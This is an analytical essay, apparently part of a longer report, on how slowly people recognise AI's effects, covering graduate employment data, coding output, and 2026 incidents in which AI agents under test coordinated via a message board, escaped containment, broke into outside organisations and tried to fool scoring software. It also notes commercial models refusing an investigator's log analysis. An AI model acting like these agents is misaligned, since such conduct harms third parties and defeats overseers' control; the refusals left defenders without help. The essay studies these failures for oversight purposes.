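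Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect on unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared 2026 with the four previous summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted work but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

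This null result is compatible with the payroll gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a café counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, but is missing from the exposed occupations in ADP's. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026 that put recent graduates' unemployment at 5.6 percent and their underemployment at 42 percent, where underemployment means working in a job that does not normally require a degree. Also, if AI had already reduced hiring in 2023 and 2024, comparing 2026 with those years would show only the change since then.

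Small samples can also hide a real change. If 1,000 graduates answered and their true unemployment rate was 6 percent, chance alone could put the measured rate anywhere from about 4.5 to 7.5 percent. Using the same survey, Dominski and Lee found in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) that unemployment among graduates of all ages in more exposed occupations had risen by 0.55 percentage points. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it cannot assign an occupation to graduates who have never had a job.

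Fairlie and Wu's result is strong evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but much weaker evidence about whether the kinds of jobs graduates get are slowly changing. The evidence as a whole suggests that entry-level hiring has weakened in office jobs exposed to AI and that AI probably contributes, but it doesn't show how much.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal dataset would cover every job in the country, with frequent updates and each worker's age and occupation. Such data would show how large the gap is and whether young people have moved to other firms. To identify the cause, researchers would also need to know when each employer adopted AI and remote work. ADP's records don't name the employers, so researchers can't add this information.

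Even when adoption dates are known, AI can look like the cause of cuts a firm had already decided to make, because a firm that plans to cut junior staff may buy AI for that purpose. A company that introduces AI in randomly chosen offices first would provide a better test. Employers who call their staff back to the office while continuing to use AI would also provide useful evidence, because junior hiring there should recover if Lambert and Schindler are right, but not if AI is the main cause.

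The two causes may also depend on each other. Deming suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which made them easier for AI to take over. If neither change would have done much alone, there is no single correct way to divide the decline between them. But the remedy would still depend on what employers can change. Lambert and Schindler think better management could solve many of the problems of remote work, whereas a decline due to AI would require more drastic policies.

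Researchers took less than three years to notice the case, but after nearly four they still do not agree on its cause. They were working under favourable conditions, with monthly payroll records and several competing teams that shared their data.

### More code but few more releases

Measures of AI's benefits can diverge as much as measures of its harms. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent. The cumulative rise was 140 percent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

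The gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, developers who used AI started 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total app use.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, a low value. A simple model shows what that implies. If AI effort *a* and human effort *h* matter equally and both start at 1, then

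output = (½ × a⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3).

Raising *a* to 2.8 while *h* stays at 1 increases output by about 24 percent. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30 percent rise in releases.

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. A company that reported only saved changes would seem to have nearly tripled its productivity with AI, just as the Social Security Administration's average waiting time made its telephone line look better than it was. The bottleneck is also partly reassuring, because it means people still control what gets released. If releases began to rise as fast as the amount of code written, programmers might have become more efficient or stopped reviewing the code. Data on faults found after release would help show which.

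Broad and narrow employment data also differ. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, national studies from Denmark and the United States find no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. But within four months of ChatGPT's release, writers on one online labour platform had 2 percent fewer jobs and earned 5.2 percent less a month. This decline is easier to attribute to AI because it soon followed a known event and occurred in one kind of work. National averages may miss it because gains elsewhere offset the loss, or because most people do other work.

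Surveys of employers' intentions can shift within months. *The Capability Transfer* reports that in the autumn, US employers expected to hire 2.4 percent fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6 percent more. Anyone who took the autumn survey as a sign of AI's effects would have had to reverse that conclusion by spring.

### What opinion is evidence of

Many recent graduates say AI has made it harder for them to get a job, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Economists are less certain. In the same article, Brynjolfsson explains why AI might affect junior workers more than senior ones, while Deming says the timing points towards remote work as the cause.

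A graduate answering a survey knows how many job applications she has sent and how many replies she has received, but not how many replies she would have received without AI. Rejection letters rarely give the real reason. Her answer is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to find work, but weak evidence of why.

Surveying more people does little to strengthen survey evidence about causes. Suppose 60 percent of graduates would blame AI if it were reducing hiring, and 50 percent would blame it after reading a year of alarming headlines even if it were not. A survey of 10,000 people could easily distinguish these rates, but researchers would have to know both in advance to interpret the result, and nobody does. Respondents who have read the same headlines are also not fully independent sources of evidence.

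Expertise in AI does not guarantee good judgement about its social effects. In METR's first trial, machine learning specialists misjudged AI's effect on programmers by more than the programmers themselves did. Industry leaders also contradict one another. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it has so far replaced fewer workers than he had predicted. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but Amodei and Altman run similar businesses and still assess the situation differently.

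If experts and the public disagree, neither group is automatically right. Experts know more about what the systems can do and may foresee harms or benefits that nobody has yet experienced, while the public knows more about what happens when a system refuses their claim. If a poll asks both groups whether AI does "more good than harm", they may answer from different experience. The question also mixes welfare with steering. The pensioners in the imagined pension office, for example, would truthfully say that AI had done them good.

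Agreement, however, consists of people's opinions. A government that wants to restrict AI needs enough people to believe that it is doing harm, whether or not they are right. People may blame AI before the cause has been established, as graduates may have done. If remote work turned out to be the main cause, a campaign against AI could succeed and leave new employees just as isolated at home. People may also be slow to recognise harm that AI is doing. *The Capability Transfer* quotes the European Central Bank as saying that existing evidence "does not yet allow this pattern to be attributed" specifically to AI or remote work, and voters who wait for that judgement to change may wait for years.

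Researchers would learn more about the transition itself if they asked survey respondents what had happened to them. They could ask whether respondents had challenged an automated decision in the past year, whether a person had reviewed it, and whether the outcome had changed. Repeating the questions in the same words every year would give early evidence of how well people can correct institutions, including those that most users like. The questions would miss anyone who did not know a machine had made the decision, so researchers would need to check a sample of answers against the institutions' records.

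## Incidents of 2026 and how long they took to recognise

In 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing broke into outside organisations' systems several times. Investigators have since worked out roughly when each break-in began and, in less detail, when people understood what had happened. Break-ins are much easier to date than any effect of AI on junior hiring, because computers keep logs, whereas nobody can name the month in which such an effect began.

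### Warning signs at OpenAI

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. The attack lasted until 13 July. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that they had done so.

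The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. In its technical report, OpenAI traces it to 8 May, when an agent had a task that it could not complete without going online. The agent tried to reach the internet through a shared server that supplied software packages, failed, and left a stray file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. More agents found these notes and added their own, until the server worked as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet.

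At about that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report does not explain how the team interpreted this. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling security incidents still did not know about the message board.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call knew that AI agents were responsible but advised that the activity was not serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this judgement. A possible reason is that agents told to hack will produce suspicious activity even when the test is going to plan, so the alert was only weak evidence that something was wrong.

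Staff reacted more strongly to the next sign. Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the server. Responders investigated the next day, found that an unauthorised user had gained administrator control of it, and opened a security incident. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. These were sensible responses to a security flaw, but staff did not yet understand what the messages and the internet access implied about the agents themselves, according to OpenAI's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Rebuilding the server happened to erase the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents were back online and had a new board.

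OpenAI's training records also contained evidence of the cause, but nobody looked for it until after the attack. Staff then found that agents had increasingly explored parts of the computer system they were not meant to use. Some had earned rewards for tasks they completed this way, which would have reinforced the behaviour.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misconduct, but did not run it on the hacking tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is weak evidence that the software would catch an unfamiliar problem, because OpenAI improved it using lessons from this one. A day's warning would also have helped only if people had acted quickly. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several groups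 of servers.

### Why the victim recognised an AI attacker first

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had detected it partly with its own AI tools. It then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, work that usually takes days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's, so it had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

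Hugging Face was right that its attacker was an AI system, but it did not know which one. It thought the system might run on an unrestricted open-weight model or a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed. Both guesses suggest a person with bad intentions behind the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, likewise presented the attack as a new stage in hacking. Policymakers who accepted that explanation would have had reason to restrict access to powerful models, but not to examine how developers test them.

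OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate a break-in to its own systems, which its staff did not connect with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Each company had only part of the evidence, and they found the cause by comparing what they had.

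Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* relays a less orderly account from Reuters, in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training process said staff sometimes struggle to monitor all the data from simultaneous tests. Hugging Face had already told the FBI about the attack by the time OpenAI linked the attack to its own agent. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

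Different circumstances probably explain much of the difference in how quickly Hugging Face and OpenAI saw the danger. Nobody should have been hacking Hugging Face's live systems, so any sign of it called for an urgent response. OpenAI had assigned its agents to hack, so its staff had to recognise when the agents had gone beyond the assignment.

### How long OpenAI took

On 20 July, OpenAI correctly attributed the attack, but the start of the detection delay is harder to determine. OpenAI's list of key events includes a file that agents left on the server on 20 April, before the events in its main account.

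| Possible starting point | Date | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| First known file left by agents | 20 April | 91 |
| Failed attempt to get online | 8 May | 73 |
| First message to other agents | 12 May | 69 |
| First successful internet access through the server | 26 May | 55 |
| Security alert traced to the test | 27 June | 23 |
| Server outage | 4 July | 16 |
| Start of the break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 |

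The figures of 91 and 73 days make OpenAI look slower than it was, because a stray file harms nobody. Nine days fairly measures how long the company took to discover that it had harmed somebody else, but leaves out the earlier chances to prevent the attack. Staff first saw the message board about 46 days before the break-in began, traced the security alert to the test 14 days before, and had to deal with the outage 7 days before. OpenAI's employees noticed the problem in time, and at least twice knew agents were involved. Their main failures were that they didn't recognise what kind of problem it was and didn't tell the people who could have stopped it.

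OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its public account, published the same day, says that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The decision of 27 June resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff had investigated that month. Ignoring the alert was careless if it was the only one, but a reasonable person might have made the same decision if there were 500 and the rest were harmless.

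### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. After six days at the company, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the second message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

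The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would score them. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of the test and expected the scoring software to check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

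OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This fits Greenblatt's earlier observation that models are more inclined to fake success when they cannot achieve it. It also suggests that developers should look for misconduct first on tasks that models cannot solve.

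Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use of its models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they state that they disclosed any important removals. They also admit that they chose some of their wording partly out of worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate.

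Wijk and colleagues' findings do not help explain the delay. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They give a somewhat longer period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI detected the problem and responded to it, so the account of what its employees saw and thought comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

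### Other breaches

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had broken into other organisations. The public learned of most of these cases only afterwards.

| Developer and target | Start | When the developer knew | Disclosure | Time from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency | 83 days |
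| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | About 4 months |

The Medicare case is the best documented, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it in November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age, used them to reconstruct the delay. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

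OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days before emailing a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Employees there opened the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and 92 days after the breach itself. OpenAI had known for the last 38 of those 92 days.

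Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He added that staff had seen "a technical situation" and so had wanted to contact technical people (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). OpenAI's responders had taken a similarly narrow view in July, when they repaired a server without asking what its users were doing.

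The hearing also produced some evidence of improvement. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that it had recently warned the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This shows that the earlier delay of almost three months was technically avoidable, though one quick warning does not establish a new standard. It also means that agents were still getting into systems they should not have entered.

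In the Google case, people disagree about the cause as well as the timing. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models, had told Google's model Gemini to retrieve information from an imaginary organisation. The organisation shared its name with a real company, and Irregular had left the test connected to the internet by mistake, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's network. In two further tests, it found login details online and used them to enter other companies' systems.

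Google blamed the test's set-up. It did not consider the break-ins misalignment, because Gemini had stopped each time it recognised that it had reached a real company, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. This argument is strongest for the first break-in, since the testers had asked the model to hack an organisation of that name. It is less convincing for the other two, where Gemini used login details belonging to companies the testers had not named. A human security tester would be expected to ask before using them.

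How Google classified the case also affected who heard about it. Google informed the three companies and the authorities, but decided that incidents without damage did not require a public announcement. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says Google publicly confirmed the incidents on a Friday in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had published the story. Anthropic had similar incidents to report, and BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* mentions that it had disclosed its own three breaches in July.

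### The incidents nobody noticed

The attack on Hugging Face helped reveal other cases. OpenAI found the Australian breaches only because it reviewed its records after the attack (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Irregular told Google about Gemini after news of the Hugging Face attack broke. OpenAI later revealed that its agents had also hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

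The number of known incidents depends heavily on who has searched and how far back. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and the review went back only to November 2025. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar breach of an Australian government website. More searching could explain a rise in reported incidents during the autumn, even if agents were misbehaving less often than in the spring.

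As in the historical record, known cases make recognition look faster than it is. Suppose ten breaches happen in May, and people discover five of them after two months and the other five after two years. The average delay calculated that October would be two months, because only the first five would be known, but the true average is 13 months.

OpenAI's list of more than 100 organisations could help correct this. If OpenAI published how many of them had noticed an intrusion before it contacted them, researchers could estimate how often victims detect such breaches unaided. If 50 out of 100 had noticed, researchers could be fairly confident that victims would expose many of the incidents a developer missed, but if only 5 had, they would have to assume that most incidents stay hidden unless the developer finds and reports them. The estimate would still leave out breaches that neither the developer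 nor the victim had noticed.

Agents may also learn to hide what they do. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors read, and it is unclear how the two findings fit together. The agents were trying to fool scoring software and made little effort to deceive people. If later agents do try to deceive people, the incidents that people discover will tend to be those in which the agents were careless.

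All of these incidents were also sudden and had a clear victim. A gradual change, such as a parliament's instructions having less and less effect, is harder to recognise because there is no log of it to consult.

### Whether the breaches worked as warning shots

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the experimental model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, can use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.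 On 27 June, the employees on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they might have had to justify letting it continue.

OpenAI writes that it made these changes in response to both the attack and the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. Much of its plan is better containment and monitoring, which can stop an agent from doing damage without making it less likely to cheat. OpenAI also promises to train models to stop when a task is impossible. This addresses the cause more directly, but outsiders cannot yet tell how well it works.

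Other people's reactions were slower or less definite. The series of breaches prompted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to call for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Such agreement among rivals is unusual, but endorsing a slowdown doesn't commit them to a date or a limit. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Australia's government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and considered making companies report such incidents, a requirement OpenAI said it would welcome. But the legislation it was planning in November would not come before parliament until 2027. In the earlier timing example, a response that took two and a half years succeeded only if AI's role in key functions grew slowly enough.

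Paul Christiano described a different difficulty in *What failure looks like*. He thought people might not manage a serious response until they had a clear warning, and that if they dealt well with small failures, they might never get a medium-sized warning. This fits the events of July, when the public got a warning because a repair failed. If the responders on 5 July had repaired the server thoroughly enough to keep the agents offline, Hugging Face would have escaped the attack, OpenAI might not have searched its old records, and Australia might never have heard about the Medicare incident.

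Developers could repair faults well and still get much of the benefit of a medium-sized failure from small ones, if they published the small ones and investigated the causes. The May message board would have been alarming enough if outside researchers had heard about it that month. But a developer has little commercial reason to announce a fault it has already fixed, and Google's decision about Gemini shows how a company can reasonably conclude that outsiders don't need to know about a harmless incident.

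Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators, gave a much starker assessment in August, speaking only for herself. She had expected to find a handful of agents that had escaped separately, and was astonished by the scale of their cooperation. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which might then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She was not predicting a takeover within six months, but she doubted that people would get another warning this clear, because later agents could hide their activity better and companies could play down what they found.

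Cotra's "more than half" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. The transcripts strongly support her on the agents' cooperation and their willingness to carry on after recognising that an action was outside their task, but less so on secrecy. The agents were also wasteful and often confused. They got in one another's way and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Some refused to take part. A simpler description is that they were trying extremely hard to pass a test, and that cheating and cooperation helped them do it.

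OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and software its customers use could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems in this test by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about Cotra's scenario, which begins inside a developer's own research systems, where OpenAI had not applied these protections.

People may miss even a clear warning if they are receiving too many others. New models appear so often that someone who only reads the headlines can hardly tell a large advance from a small one. People also follow different news sources and worry about different things, such as jobs, surveillance or extinction, so no single event is likely to alarm them all. When the Gemini case came out, Engadget wrote that the story "probably sounds familiar to you at this point". In the study of Twitter posts about the weather, people likewise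 stopped remarking on extremes that kept returning.

Repetition can also strengthen a warning, because a fault that appears at several companies is hard to blame on one careless developer. But Engadget attributes breaches at four companies partly to test set-ups by the same contractor, Irregular, so they are less independent than they look. That explanation does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own test environment.

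There is little evidence of what the public concluded. In an Australian survey in August, 44 percent of respondents saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity, while most of the rest were torn or unsure. The attack on Hugging Face was public by then, but the Medicare breach was not. Without answers to the same question from before July, the survey cannot show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

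People who heed a warning may still disagree about how to respond. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Americans took it as a reason to speed up their own research. The breaches of 2026 led Amodei to ask for a slower pace, but the companies closest to the attack also saw reasons to use AI more widely. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready for their own defence, and OpenAI recommends deeper adoption of AI against attackers who move faster than people can. Both may be right about security, but an organisation that follows their advice will depend more on AI systems to detect when other AI systems have gone wrong.

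## Forecasts, thresholds and warning levels fixed in advance

After an event such as the attack on Hugging Face, people can argue indefinitely about how serious a warning it was. They could settle part of that argument beforehand by writing down what would count as serious. Nobody could then claim in hindsight to have expected something else, and it would be harder for people to relax their standards as they get used to new events.

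A test fixed in advance also limits selective reporting. Suppose an agency publishes ten independent figures about its AI systems, and each is as likely to improve as to get worse when nothing has really changed. At least one will improve 99.9 percent of the time, so a minister who chooses a figure afterwards can nearly always announce progress. Critics can be selective too. If each figure has a 5 percent chance of looking alarming by chance alone, at least one of the ten will do so about 40 percent of the time.

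A useful test needs a measurable event, a judge with no stake in the result, and a response stated in advance. Before changing the rules for unpaid carers, the parliament in the pension office example could tell auditors to check 500 claims six months after the change. If more than 25 payments broke the new law, the office would be barred from automating anything else until it had fixed the problem. Using auditors would prevent the office from judging its own work, and the ban would prevent it from publishing a bad result and carrying on as before.

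The response matters because people can accept a measurement and still disagree about what follows from it. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes this problem for tests of how well AI can do AI research. Some experts think strong results would point to an economic transformation, while others doubt the effects would be so large.

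### Seven indicators and six levels

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which proposes a warning scheme with seven indicators. The scheme applies to AI the method intelligence agencies use when they list the signs that would precede a threat and then watch for them. The last column of the table is an inference about whether the attack on Hugging Face showed each indicator.

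| Indicator | Meaning | Seen in the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned | Disputed: the agents tried to fool scoring software but made little effort to deceive people |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control | Yes, the coordination |
| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs | Weak evidence: agents disguised some actions on a small scale |
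| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Unclear: agents got back online after a repair, perhaps only to finish their tasks |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or other resources beyond set limits | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but was not the intended one | Plausible: training had rewarded some forbidden exploration |
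| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment over repeated deployments | Unclear: the known changes happened in training |

In one example of goal misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent on a simple computer game where a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had always earned the reward.

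The warning levels combine the kind of behaviour with where it occurs. "Production" means ordinary use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No sign of any indicator, even in research |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in one system, and/or signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
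| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; and/or systems able to operate outside their limits while undermining safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms broken, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system pursuing misaligned goals with effects that cascade through connected systems |

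### What level 2026 reached

The agents in the 2026 breaches were in training or under test when they broke in, so a developer could argue that the breaches belong at level 1. But the companies whose servers the agents entered had not agreed to be part of a controlled test. If those servers count as part of the real world, the breaches were at least isolated incidents, and several breaches at different developers would support level 3.

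The same events could also reach level 4. The agents that attacked Hugging Face operated far outside their assignment and got around the barriers meant to keep them offline, which fits the second half of that level. The first half lists four conditions without specifying whether one is enough or all four must hold. The Institute for Security and Technology leaves out the second half in its summary of the scheme. A reader who relies on that summary and requires all four conditions would reject level 4, because the incidents were not widespread in ordinary use.

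Because Google did not consider Gemini's break-ins misalignment, it could also deny that they counted toward any indicator. The scheme does not appoint anyone to decide such questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position even on which level applied when they published, but they write that all seven indicators had already appeared in research and production. That would rule out levels 0 and 1 before any of the 2026 breaches.

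Some of their evidence could have a more ordinary explanation. As an example of goal misgeneralisation, they cite an analysis that found security flaws in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files. A programmer who wrote such code would simply be careless or badly trained, so this sign has the same weakness as the inspector's rising complaints.

The levels also lack a time limit and a stated response. Researchers cannot undo the discovery of deceptive behaviour in an experiment, so it is unclear how the level could return to 0. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say they will later publish measures to reduce the risk. They acknowledge that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that at the highest levels people may have too little time to contain them.

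The scheme is more useful as a shared list of what to look for than as an alarm. A company and a regulator that disagreed about the overall level could still agree that agents had gained forbidden access. More precise wording, such as "three or more developers in twelve months", would settle some of the remaining disagreements.

A larger gap is that none of the seven indicators measures how much influence people have left. They all describe what AI systems do, even though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect models to gain influence gradually over social and economic decisions and discuss people surrendering control by choice. The imagined pension office could stay at level 0 while its last caseworkers retired, because its software never deceives anyone or exceeds its instructions.

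### Grading a scenario

Forecasts that contain dates and numbers are easier to check than warning levels. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then become far more capable than people during 2027. The group concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

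The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score rose about a fifth as much, to 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

Even a numerical prediction can leave room for dispute. The group published a graph predicting the length of coding tasks AI would be able to complete, but the graph contained an error. Actual progress was at 66 percent of the pace on the graph but 104 percent of the pace in a central version of the model behind it. The overall grade also depends on how the results are combined. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The group preferred categories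 because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. That is a good reason, but the group gave it after seeing the results. Something predicted to take two years would take about 3.4 years at 58 percent of the predicted pace and 2.4 years at 84 percent.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The two grades are not strictly comparable, because the forecasters had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the scenario began. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of them gave this revision as the main reason for a very low grade on that measure.

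Their largest error was about public attention. They had expected AI to become much more prominent among the public's concerns, but the survey they had chosen showed no change. They now wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right, but a test is fixed in advance to prevent people from replacing a measure after an unwelcome result. It would be better to keep the old measure and add a new one for future years. The error also matters because agreement depends on public attention, and the public's reaction, at least on that survey, did not keep up with the technology, which moved at roughly the expected speed.

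These grades measure how fast AI is developing, not whether the transition is going well. *AI 2027* has two endings, one of them a catastrophe, and they split only late in the story, so being "on track" is compatible with either. One commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

The scenario contained one checkable prediction about behaviour, that models in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote to the prediction had excluded anything that users deliberately provoked, and users had provoked some of Grok's behaviour but not all of it. The AI Futures Project left open whether the prediction had failed.

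The group also warned in February that it would probably still be hard to tell at the end of 2026 whether the scenario's takeoff would begin in 2027. People who regularly grade a detailed forecast may still not see an abrupt change coming until shortly before it happens.

### What forecasting panels missed

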